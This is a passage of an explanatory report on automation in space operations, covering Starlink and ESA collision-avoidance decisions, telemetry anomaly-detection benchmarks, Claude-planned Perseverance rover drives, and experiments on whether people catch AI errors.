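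Sometimes the maintainers must first decide what the program should do. Curl used to mishandle numerical internet addresses that ended in a stray full stop, such as "192.168.0.1.", and could accept the wrong kind of security certificate for them. Stenberg made curl ignore the full stop, as browsers seem to do. At least one user objected because they had expected an error message. Either solution would have fixed the flaw, and a test could check only the one Stenberg chose.

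## Deciding when a satellite should move to avoid a collision

A satellite operator can't test whether a predicted collision will happen, so the operator has to decide from a probability, usually at least a day ahead, whether to fire the thrusters. At ESA and NASA, analysts study each serious warning and people make the decision. SpaceX leaves the decision to software for its Starlink internet satellites, which now make more than a thousand avoidance maneuvers a day.

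Moving a satellite uses fuel and can interrupt its work. But a collision with anything more than about 10 cm across would probably destroy the satellite, according to *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020). The fragments then endanger other satellites, as happened after an American Iridium satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009.

### Tracking data and warnings

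Radars and telescopes measure an object's position at particular moments. Software fits an orbit to the measurements and projects it forward. Operators often know more about their own satellites, because many carry GPS receivers and the operators know when they plan to fire the thrusters. They can share this as an ephemeris, a table of the satellite's expected positions.

A US Space Force squadron compares the predicted paths of objects in orbit and sends a conjunction data message when two will pass close to each other. The message contains the time of closest approach, both objects' positions and velocities, and the uncertainty of each. ESA typically gets about three messages a day on each conjunction over a week.

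Satellite operators receive collision warnings only about tracked objects. In 2020, American sensors tracked about 19,000 objects, while low orbit held an estimated 900,000 or more pieces of debris at least 1 cm in radius. Most of these pieces are small, and shielding can stop some of them, but analysts cannot decide to move a satellite to avoid untracked pieces that shielding can't stop.

The data on tracked satellites also have gaps. In its half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) complains that many operators publish no ephemeris or stop publishing for long periods. Some files wrongly showed a satellite in a stable orbit on a path back to the ground, and others understated the uncertainty in the positions. After a launch, the squadron can take from a day to several weeks to catalogue the new satellites and start screening them. SpaceX has an interest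 in this complaint because it wants the regulator to impose the same reporting duties on its competitors that it has itself.

### Why a position days ahead is a cloud

A satellite in low orbit covers about 7.5 km every second, so small errors grow quickly. If it is moving 1 cm per second faster than estimated, its orbit is slightly larger and each lap takes slightly longer, so after one day it is about 2.6 km behind its predicted position. Drag adds to the error because the thin upper atmosphere expands when the Sun is active, and nobody can forecast solar activity precisely. A prediction several days ahead therefore gives a region of possible positions, usually stretched along the direction of travel. New tracking data normally shrink this region as the encounter approaches.

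The cloud of possible positions allows for errors in measurement and drag, but not for unannounced manoeuvres by another operator. If the other satellite fires its thrusters and changes its speed by 1 cm per second, it will be kilometres from its predicted position a day later, perhaps far outside the cloud. The conjunction message may then show a safe-looking miss distance and a small uncertainty, both calculated from an orbit the satellite has left.

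### From the cloud to a probability

Two satellites usually pass each other so fast that analysts can treat their paths as straight lines. *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model* (Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which uses a plane at right angles to the satellites' relative velocity. Software combines the uncertainty about both positions into one cloud on this plane, and the sizes of both objects into one disc. The collision probability is the share of the cloud inside the disc.

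If the disc is much smaller than the cloud, the cloud is about equally dense everywhere inside it. Multiplying the density at the disc's centre by its area, π*R*², then gives a good approximation:

*P* = *R*² / (2σ<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>y</sub>) · exp(−½(*x*²/σ<sub>x</sub>² + *y*²/σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here *P* is the collision probability and *R* is the two objects' combined radius. The predicted miss distance has components *x* and *y* along the two axes of the plane, and σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>y</sub> are the standard deviations of the combined position error along those axes. All lengths must be in the same unit.

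The next table uses a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss distance of 300 m along one axis, with the same σ on both axes. Many operators consider moving a satellite when the probability of collision reaches 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

| σ | *R*²/(2σ²) | Exponential factor | *P* | Above 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.00006 | No |
| 150 m | 0.0022 | 0.135 | 0.0003 | Yes |
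| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.956 | 0.00005 | No |

Only the middle case triggers a move. The other two have almost the same probability, for opposite reasons. With a σ of 100 m, the positions are known well enough to make a collision unlikely. With a σ of 1,000 m, they are known so poorly that the cloud is spread thin and little of it lies inside the disc. Even worse tracking would lower the probability further, so an operator who relied on the threshold alone could make a conjunction look safer by collecting less data.

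An analyst can guard against this by calculating the highest probability that any σ would give for the same miss distance. In this example, it is about 0.0004 at a σ of 212 m. Since that is above the threshold, the low figure in the last row does not show that the satellite is safe, and the analyst should ask for more tracking. If the predicted miss distance stayed at 300 m, the probability would be practically zero if new measurements reduced σ to 50 m, but the satellite should move if they reduced σ to 150 m.

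The same figures show why SpaceX objects to overconfident data. If an operator claims a σ of 100 m when the true value is 150 m, the calculated collision probability falls from 0.0003 to 0.00006, which is below the warning threshold.

### Analysts at ESA and NASA, software at Starlink

ESA's missions in low orbit use collision probability thresholds between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and analysts start watching a close approach at about a tenth of the mission's threshold. If the risk comes close to the threshold, ESA's Space Debris Office alerts the satellite's control team a few days ahead, and they work with orbit specialists on a possible manoeuvre. Similarly, a specialist team at NASA assesses close approaches for its uncrewed satellites, generally against a threshold of 0.0001, and advises each mission's managers, who decide whether to move the satellite.

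Starlink satellites receive conjunction data from the ground, and their software plans and carries out avoidance manoeuvres without waiting for approval, so SpaceX's staff are on the loop. The satellites move when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold about 330 times lower than usual. SpaceX also applies criteria based on the miss distance.

A threshold this low gives good protection against poor data. In the example above, a Starlink satellite would move in all three cases, and for any σ between about 65 m and 13 km, whereas the usual threshold triggers a move only between about 110 m and 670 m. The lower threshold also leads to many more manoeuvres. Of the 15,321 conjunctions that ESA recorded between 2015 and 2019, 30 had a final probability of at least one in 10,000, while 515 reached one in a million. At SpaceX's threshold, ESA's teams would have had at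 least 17 times as many cases to act on.

SpaceX's counts of collision-avoidance manoeuvres have quadrupled in eighteen months. The first two figures below come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and the third comes from Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The last figure is the sum of the 65,137 and 142,015 manoeuvres that SpaceX reported for its two generations of satellites.

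| Six months to the end of | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The large jump in Starlink's collision-avoidance maneuvers in early 2025 is a poor measure of how crowded space had become, because SpaceX also lowered its threshold for moving a satellite, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. The fleet has also been growing. In the latest period, older satellites each moved about 36 times a year and newer ones about 46 times.

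SpaceX could not have people make these decisions the way ESA does. The latest count averages about 1,140 manoeuvres a day. At three hours of analysis each, SpaceX would need more than 400 analysts on duty every day. At ten minutes each, it would need 24, but they would have time for little more than comparing a probability with a threshold, which software does just as well.

Almost none of the manoeuvres prevent a collision. If every conjunction had been exactly at the threshold, the 207,152 manoeuvres would have prevented 0.06 collisions on average, a rate of one every eight years. The true number is probably higher, because some conjunctions were much riskier. SpaceX can tolerate so many false alarms because each uses only a little fuel, but a year without a collision is weak evidence that its software works well.

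### Aeolus and Starlink 44

On 28 August 2019, ESA and SpaceX exchanged emails about a conjunction predicted for 2 September between Aeolus, ESA's wind-measuring satellite, and Starlink 44. The collision probability was then about 1 in 50,000, and neither side saw a need to move. Over the following days it rose above 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said afterwards that a fault in its paging system had kept its on-duty operator from seeing the messages about the increase. ESA acted alone and moved Aeolus to a higher altitude about half an orbit before the closest approach.

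The tracking had worked, and the updated warnings gave ESA enough time to act, but ESA had no way to tell whether SpaceX had decided not to move or had not read the messages. That matters because two evasive moves can cancel out. If both satellites climb 400 m, they pass as close to each other as if neither had moved.

Under SpaceX's present threshold, Starlink 44 would probably have moved days earlier, because the first estimate of the collision risk, 1 in 50,000, was nearly 70 times the level at which Starlink satellites now move. However, the Aeolus team would still have needed to know about that move before planning its own.

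### Forecasting how the risk will change

In the Aeolus case, the collision probability rose after the two teams had discussed it, and a good forecast could have warned them. ESA tested whether machine learning could provide such forecasts in a two-month competition that began in October 2019. The 96 teams that entered received the conjunction messages issued until two days before closest approach, which is about when ESA has to plan a manoeuvre, and had to predict the collision probability in the last message.

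Uriot and colleagues compared the entries with a simple forecast that the collision probability would not change. Only 12 teams beat it. The score combined how far a team's predictions for risky conjunctions (those with a probability of at least one in a million) were from the final values with how well the team separated those conjunctions from the others. Lower scores were better. The simple forecast scored 0.694 and the winner 0.556, an improvement of 20%.

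Even this overstates the progress. The winner predicted the size of the risk more accurately than the simple forecast but was slightly worse at separating risky conjunctions from harmless ones. It mostly used hand-picked rules, such as raising the estimate for conjunctions just below the cut-off, and the team had partly used trial and error to find the risky cases in the test data. When the organisers later tried the method on other random selections of conjunctions, it was 14% worse than the simple forecast at separating the two groups. A standard machine-learning method was only 1.3% better than the simple forecast on the same selections.

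The top ten teams all missed the same 11 of the 150 risky conjunctions. In these cases, the collision probability jumped from very low to very high in the final two days, with no visible trend beforehand. The objects' positions had been unusually uncertain, which suggests that better tracking would have helped more than a better model. The organisers recommended that future models predict a range of outcomes instead of one number.

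*Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) took this approach and predicted the contents of the next message together with their uncertainty. Training data is scarce because collisions are rare and space agencies are reluctant to share their records, so *Spacecraft Collision Risk Assessment with Probabilistic Programming* (2020) introduced a simulator that generates realistic conjunctions for training.

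Predicting when the next message will arrive is also useful, because an analyst can wait for better data only if it will come in time. The model in *Conjunction Data Messages for Space Collision Behave as a Poisson Process* (2023) predicted this with a typical error of six hours, compared with ten and a half for a simple baseline. That is a clearer gain than the competition produced, though on an easier question.

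The most recent results come from Tok and colleagues, who work with Turkey's space research institute. Early forecasts are useful to them because their satellites have electric thrusters, which are weak and need more time to move a satellite out of danger. The team trained a neural network to predict the collision probability in the next message and tested it on 133 conjunctions. It identified 13 of the 16 risky ones and raised five false alarms among the other 117.

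This looks much better than the competition results, but Tok and colleagues did not report how well the simple forecast would have done on the same conjunctions. Risky cases also made up 12% of the test, compared with 3.4% of ESA's full database. At the lower rate, the same error rates would reduce the precision of the warnings from 72% to about 40%. In one of the published examples, the network predicted a probability of 0.00002 and the next message gave 0.00012. An operator who used the usual threshold and trusted the forecast would not have prepared a move.

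All these studies also count a forecast as correct if it matches a later message, because there have been almost no collisions to compare it with. If an operator's ephemeris is wrong throughout, a model can predict every message accurately and still miss a dangerous approach.

### What space-tracking staff want from automation

Few studies have asked the people who work with these systems what would make them trust automation. In *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) interviewed roughly eight people who track objects for the US military about MACHINA, software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes. MACHINA affects which objects get fresh measurements, and so how uncertain their positions are, but it does not decide on avoidance manoeuvres.

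The staff wanted more automation, especially if it could determine an object's position with fewer observations. They also wanted to see the reasons for a schedule and preview its effects. One complained that many observations failed for reasons users could not see. They insisted on setting the priorities themselves, since they might know about a political crisis or a change in the commander's plans that was missing from the software's data. One also wanted people to approve each schedule before the telescopes carried it out.

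These wishes are sensible, but the interviews can't show whether explanations would help staff catch mistakes. Three of the participants were also testing MACHINA for its developers, so they were not typical users.

Some distrust has a technical basis. The Space Review's *Space sensemaking and space domain understanding*, an opinion piece from the tracking company ExoAnalytic, argues that low orbit needs far more observations before operators can rely on automatic decisions. If errors are independent and no later step catches them, four automated steps that are each right 99% of the time are all right about 96% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure falls to 66%. ExoAnalytic sells tracking data and so has an interest in this argument, but the incomplete files that SpaceX describes support it.

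When the software works well, the people watching it have little to do. *Human Factors for Space Operators* warns that satellite operators who move from being in the loop to being on the loop face the same problems of complacency and fatigue as air traffic controllers. *Bridging the Gap* suggests regular drills, because people who rarely see a real alert stop expecting one. For Starlink, drills would be most useful for cases that software can't settle, such as when an operator doesn't answer or an ephemeris makes no physical sense.

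### Who should yield

When one satellite avoids collisions automatically and a human team controls the other, the operators need to agree in advance which satellite will move. NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that Starlink satellites will move and NASA's will hold their course, so that the two don't move into each other's path. The rule suits both sides because Starlink's software can react within hours, while a human team may need days. NASA's analysts also don't have to guess what the software will do.

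SpaceX uses a different arrangement with some satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits on their way up or down. The other operator is responsible for avoiding a collision while the encounter is far off, and Starlink takes over closer to the time. If the other operator does nothing or too little, Starlink can still move. Neither side has to contact the other about every conjunction, so a missed email like the one in 2019 would do less harm.

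The handover works only if the first operator stops manoeuvring when its turn is over. Even a well-justified late move by a human team could steer its satellite into the path that Starlink's software has just chosen. The operators should agree on a time for the handover and publish any planned moves before then. Stilwell and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025. The air traffic controller had made the helicopter's pilot responsible for keeping clear and assumed that the pilot could do so.

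Proposals for automation usually keep a person in charge of the final decision. *Space AI* (2025), for example, recommends automating well-defined steps, such as calculating possible manoeuvres, and having a person approve the result "when time allows". This is reasonable for a single operator, but it can make coordination between two operators harder. If the person approving Starlink's move took an hour longer than expected, the other team could not tell whether the satellite was about to move. A prompt automatic move that both teams can predict may be safer than a better move made late.

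Making an automatic operator such as Starlink always yield also gives the operators of the satellites it avoids less reason to publish good data or choose emptier orbits. SpaceX says that, outside its agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months. Ten satellites, most of them Chinese or Argentine, accounted for roughly 13,500 of Starlink's moves, about 6.5% of the total. One Chinese satellite caused 1,809, or about ten a day.

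Complaints come from both sides, as Bela reported in the South China Morning Post. In 2021, China told the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. It said that one of the satellites had been manoeuvring continuously and that China did not know its manoeuvring strategy. Automatic avoidance makes a satellite harder for others to predict unless they receive its planned path and can rely on it.

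SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details. When SpaceX can't reach the other operator in a high-risk conjunction, it moves its own satellite. This is the best choice available, but the software then has to avoid the other satellite using a predicted path that doesn't account for any manoeuvre that satellite may be about to make.

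## Watching spacecraft health and planning rover drives

A spacecraft can also be lost to an onboard fault, such as a power regulator switching off or a processor resetting. Engineers on Earth have to work out what happened from telemetry, the measurements the craft sends back about its own condition. AI models can help them search telemetry for faults. In December 2025, NASA also used an AI model to plan two drives of its Perseverance rover on Mars, where nobody could have stepped in if the plan had been wrong.

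### Two normal readings and one fault

A satellite may report thousands of measurements, such as temperatures and electric currents. An alarm is usually triggered when one of them crosses a fixed limit. *Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a measurement often has a "soft" limit and a wider "hard" limit. Some missions add conditional limits, which apply only when another reading has a certain value, for example when a unit is in a particular working mode.

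Fixed limits miss faults in which every reading stays within its range. In this invented example, a heater warms a fuel line:

| Time | Heater current (limit 2 A) | Temperature (limits 5–35 °C) | Predicted temperature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 0 A | 10 °C | 10 °C | 0 °C |
| 12:00 | 1.5 A | 24 °C | 25 °C | 1 °C |
| 15:00 | 1.5 A | 14 °C | 25 °C | 11 °C |

At 15:00 both readings are within limits, but the line is cold even though the heater is drawing its usual current. The heater may have come loose, or the temperature sensor may have failed. An engineer could write a conditional limit for this pair, but 1,000 measurements form almost 500,000 pairs.

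A model learns such relationships from past data. Here it has learned how warm the line gets at each current, so it predicts the next temperature and compares it with the measured one. If the error is normally below 3 °C, an error of 11 °C raises an alarm. The alarm doesn't show whether a heater is loose or a sensor is broken, so an engineer still has to investigate.

Other models reconstruct recent readings instead of predicting the next one. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes two detectors. In one of them, a neural network compresses about half an hour of telemetry into 16 numbers and reconstructs it from them. The network was trained on mostly ordinary telemetry, so it reconstructs unusual readings badly, and a large error raises an alarm.

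### Few faults and many routine surprises

Spacecraft rarely break, so researchers have few faults to train or test a model on. In 2024, ESA published years of real telemetry with the unusual events labelled. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, describe the data, which come from three missions. Two of them form the benchmark:

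| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration (anonymised) | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Channels (streams of measurements) | 76 | 100 |
| Channels monitored for faults | 58 | 47 |
| Labelled events | 200 | 644 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |
| Communication gaps | 4 | 0 |

An anomaly is an unplanned and unwanted change. A rare nominal event is unusual but expected, such as a manoeuvre, a calibration or an eclipse.

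Both missions had fewer than ten anomalies a year, and these were of many kinds, so a model may have to detect a fault that was absent from its training data. An ordinary mission probably offers even fewer examples, because ESA looked for missions with faults that limit alarms had trouble detecting. A study for ESA (2024) used telemetry from the agency's small test satellite OPS-SAT to test two methods designed to learn from a handful of faults. One improved clearly with very few examples, though it still needed some, and the other gained little.

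Many detectors therefore learn what normal telemetry looks like and flag anything else, so a change of operating mode looks like a fault. When a satellite switches on an instrument, its power use and temperatures may change together, and a model trained on the old mode makes large errors. Only 31 of the 644 labelled events on Mission 2 were real anomalies, so a detector that flagged every labelled event and nothing else would have a precision of about 5% for real anomalies.

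Telemetry alone can't always show whether an event is an anomaly. A reset is routine if engineers commanded it and an anomaly if they did not, so the detector also needs the record of commands. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2025) report in *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection* that engineers would accept a false alarm the first time a new kind of routine event occurred, but not when that kind of event occurred again.

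The labels are also incomplete. The team started from engineers' anomaly reports, and algorithms then found several real anomalies that the reports had missed, though these usually had little practical importance. As in the NSA's test of SKYNET, a correct alarm about an unlabelled anomaly would count as a false alarm.

### How the methods scored

ESA's engineers put avoiding false alarms first. Each one takes time to investigate, and they stop using a system that is often wrong, much as security analysts ignore noisy alerts. The benchmark's main score reflects this:

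score = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

*R* is the share of events detected, and an event counts as detected if an alarm overlaps any part of it. *P* is the precision of the alarms multiplied by the share of normal time without an alarm. Without this correction, a single alarm lasting the whole period would overlap every event and get a perfect score of 1.

Leaving out the correction, the score equals 1.25 times the number of correct alarms, divided by the number of all alarms plus a quarter of the number of events. For a detector that scores 0.7, an extra alarm raises the score only if it is more than 56% likely to be right (0.7 / 1.25). The score thus penalises a miss slightly less than a false alarm. That is reasonable for a tool that supplements the existing limits, but it would be indefensible if the detector were the satellite's only protection.

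Kotowski and colleagues tested common methods on all channels and on small, easier subsets. These were the best results, with precision corrected as above:

| Test | Best method | Precision | Events detected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Telemanom (forecasting) | 99.9% | 42% | 0.786 |
| Mission 1, all channels | Telemanom (forecasting) | 5% | 87% | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Windowed isolation forest | 95% | 94% | 0.949 |
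| Mission 2, all channels | Simple statistical threshold | 20% | 97% | 0.241 |

More channels create more chances for a false alarm. At 5% precision, engineers could face up to 19 false alarms for each correct one. The good result on 11 channels of Mission 2 is also less impressive than it looks, because that test contained mostly sudden, obvious changes from routine events. Across all of Mission 2's channels, no method could accurately distinguish the nine real anomalies from the routine events.

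Results from 2026 look much better. Alcarria and colleagues retrained their detectors each month on the previous month's telemetry, without labels. They report 85% precision with 41% of events detected on Mission 1, and 72% precision with 62% of events detected on Mission 2. The score was about 0.70 on both missions.

However, the Mission 2 detector flagged about 20% of normal time, or nearly five hours a day. Since any overlap between an alarm and an event counts as a detection, alarms scattered at random over a fifth of the mission would also "detect" at least a fifth of the events. The researchers also chose each mission's model type after analysing its complete data, including the months they later tested on. Monthly retraining is also risky because a component that deteriorates slowly may look normal to a model trained on last month's readings.

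Models trained on labelled faults did well in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026). The best one reached 83% precision and detected 63% of events on all channels of Mission 1. But the paper reports 98% accuracy for this model, while its formula for accuracy would give 56% at that precision and detection rate. The team may have scored this model moment by moment instead of event by event, so its results may not be comparable with the others.

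### AISHGO and the Google prototype

ESA's AISHGO project, which also involved the German space agency DLR, developed two tools for engineers. With the first, SMAI, engineers describe a known pattern and the software searches new telemetry for it. For example, they can search for every time a unit changed its configuration without being sent a command. This lets them distinguish commanded resets from uncommanded ones, and they can read the rule behind each alarm, but SMAI won't find a fault that nobody has thought to describe.

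By May 2025, the team had built SMAI into the telemetry software at ESA's and DLR's control centres, but was still adding the function that tracks slow trends over several years.

The second tool, AIIA, helps engineers at ground stations predict faults and investigate incidents. The team tested its predictions on 2019–2024 records from the atomic clocks at two stations. The software flagged several known problems, on average about a week early, and one that the engineers had not noticed at the time. The result is useful, but it comes from old data, and Policella and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the software raised. They had also considered models that learn normal behaviour, but the clocks had been outside their specifications so often that there was too little normal data to learn from. The version they tested relied partly on fixed limits.

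AIIA also includes an LLM called Engi, which answers questions using past incident reports, emails and chats. A second model checks whether the retrieved documents support the answer. In May 2025, users were still testing Engi and the team was still trying to reduce its hallucinations. The project listed measures of success, such as time saved and predictive accuracy, but its paper gives no values for them.

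Even less is public about a prototype tool for large satellite fleets from Google and The Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation. The Aerospace Corporation's press release, *Aerospace and Google Public Sector Collaborate to Modernize Satellite Anomaly Resolution* (2026), gives the example of a momentum wheel, which helps control the satellite's orientation, oscillating only when a particular instrument is on. It says the tool can connect such behaviour with recent instrument use or space weather and suggest causes. The release contains no test results, so these capabilities are aims for now. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations* calls the prototype an early demonstration and says that operators remain responsible for the response.

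False alarms will matter more in such fleets. If 1,000 satellites each raised one false alarm a week, engineers would have about 143 a day to investigate. At ten minutes each, that is a full day's work for three people.

### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 m and 246 m along the rim of Jezero Crater on routes planned largely by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For 28 years, human drivers had planned the routes of Mars rovers by choosing waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. NASA describes how its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used the model:

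1. Claude received images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, and data on the slope of the terrain. Human planners use the same material.
2. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous route with waypoints.
3. Engineers ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.
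4. They sent the commands to Mars, and the rover carried them out.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

NASA's own material shows that people contributed to the route, although the agency also says the AI created it "without the input of human route planners". In NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, a map of the second drive marks an opening stretch that the drivers had planned from the rover's images of the ground ahead. Anthropic reports that the drivers also divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor, because ground-level images that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides.

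Anthropic calls the changes minor, though as Claude's developer it has an interest in saying so. The correction may have been small on the map, but sand beside a narrow corridor is a serious hazard for a rover. Neither organisation has published a full list of the changes.

### What the simulator adds, and what it can't know

A person asked to approve a list of waypoints can judge only whether the route looks sensible. A simulation also shows them where the rover should be at each stage, which hazards it is likely to meet and whether its flight software will accept the commands. Because the simulator works independently of the model that planned the route, it would have shown the error if Claude had written a command that turned the rover the wrong way, however convincing the plan looked. Software maintainers get a similar check when they run a program to see whether it crashes.

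But a simulator models only the terrain that engineers give it. If the elevation data omit a rock, the planner may route the rover over it and the simulator will show clear ground. Checking 500,000 variables won't reveal the rock if the relevant ones all depend on the same data. The ripples are an example, since Anthropic says the clearer view of them came from ground-level images, not the simulation.

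Soft ground is especially hard to judge from pictures. In 2009, NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in sand and never got out. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) matches Perseverance's wheel tracks with pictures taken before it drove there and with the response of its suspension, and uses them to train a model that predicts how easily the rover could cross similar ground. The paper tests the model on a rover on Earth, but mostly on flat ground with large rocks, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work on sand.

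Engineers can partly compensate by repeating the simulation with softer sand or more wheel slip than they expect. If the rover completes the drive only under the most favourable assumptions, the person approving it has good reason to ask for another route.

### Approval before the drive

At the time of the drives, a signal took about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. If an engineer had seen a hazard in an image and immediately sent a command to stop, the command would have reached the rover at least 40 minutes after it took the image. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). At its average speed on that drive, the rover would have driven another 65 m before it received the command.

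The engineers are therefore in the loop before the drive, but nobody on Earth can be on the loop during it, so the rover has to be kept within limits instead. Between waypoints, Perseverance's navigation software chooses a path around obstacles, but only inside "keep-in zones". Approving the drive means accepting any path the software might choose in those zones, so the engineers need to check the whole area as well as the planned line. After the drive, they can see what the software did. An animation in NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths it evaluated, which helps the drivers understand its choice.

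The last defence is safe mode, in which a spacecraft stops non-essential work, protects its power supply and radio link, and waits for instructions. Waiting is usually safe for a rover on firm ground, but it would be fatal during a landing, so a landing craft has to continue despite a fault.

ESA says that recovering from safe mode is typically challenging, so a detector that can trigger it needs very few false alarms. If the detector had 5% precision, 19 of every 20 safe modes it triggered would be unnecessary. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) uses ESA's benchmark to test models for small computers of the kind a spacecraft might carry. With the precision reported so far, it would be wiser to have such a model send a warning to Earth and let simpler, well-tested limits trigger safe mode.

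### More exploration or a longer-lived rover

According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route, which could let them fit in more drives and collect more scientific data. This saving is estimated rather than measured, however, and faster planning allows more drives only if planning time is what limits them. If the limit is the rover's power supply, for example, the engineers save work but the rover doesn't travel further.

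Suppose that human planning allows 100 drives a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the rover, and that AI planning allows 150 drives a year but doubles the risk of each. Over five years, AI planning would raise the chance of losing the rover from about 5% to 14%, but it would also raise the expected number of completed drives from 488 to 696, because the rover would probably survive and complete more drives each year.

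By this measure, AI-planned drives could be about 12 times as risky as human-planned ones before the advantage disappeared. At that level of risk, the team would have a 60% chance of losing the rover within five years. NASA would be very unlikely to accept this, because a count of drives leaves out the rover's scientific value and the difficulty of replacing it. Perseverance carries instruments and collects samples at a site that scientists chose because it may have preserved signs of ancient life, and nobody can repair the rover or quickly send another.

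Two successful drives are almost no evidence of which of these risks is closer to the truth. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of loss is below 1 in 1,000 per drive would take about 3,000 drives without a loss, or 20 years at 150 drives a year.

JPL could learn more quickly by having the model plan routes that earlier rovers have already driven. Drivers who didn't know whether a person or the model had planned a route could mark what they would change and compare the hazards with what the rover met. This would reveal dangerous mistakes without risking a rover. The test would be most useful for long routes, since JPL hopes AI will help rovers drive a kilometre or more. More of such a route would lie beyond what the rover can photograph from its starting point, so drivers would have fewer ground-level images to help them catch mistakes like the one at the sand ripples.

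## Experiments on whether people catch machine errors

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people work with an AI system on cases with known answers, much like the blind test of rover routes. To judge whether a person's check adds anything, they need to know how often the person is right alone, how often the two are right together, and how often the machine is right alone, which many experiments leave out.

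### Person alone, machine alone and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

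In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. With only two possible answers, a person who overruled the AI either corrected a mistake or made a new one. Out of 1,000 reviews, the AI would misjudge 270. If people corrected 90 of those mistakes and made 130 new ones, they would get 690 right (69%), which is 140 more than they would alone but 40 fewer than the AI would.

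The result was very different when people identified birds with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 170 of the AI's 270 mistakes per 1,000 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. Across the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

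Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from fixed options, as in alert triage (*g* = −0.27), and slightly better when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. The gain offers little reassurance about intelligence reports, because a better text can still contain false statements that nobody has caught.

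Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The −0.35 estimate is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated review.

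A check that lowers accuracy can still be worth having if one kind of error is much worse than the other. For example, a reviewer who correctly removes 90 civilians from a target list and wrongly removes 130 militants makes the list less accurate, but may save 90 innocent people.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on advice in a military task. The 9,000 participants were adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by shape, and practised on five pictures. They then judged ten more under time pressure, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers decided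 at random whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in training.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on the AI most, and those with the most background relied on it least. Background was measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In the researchers' model, people with the least background had a 20% probability of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

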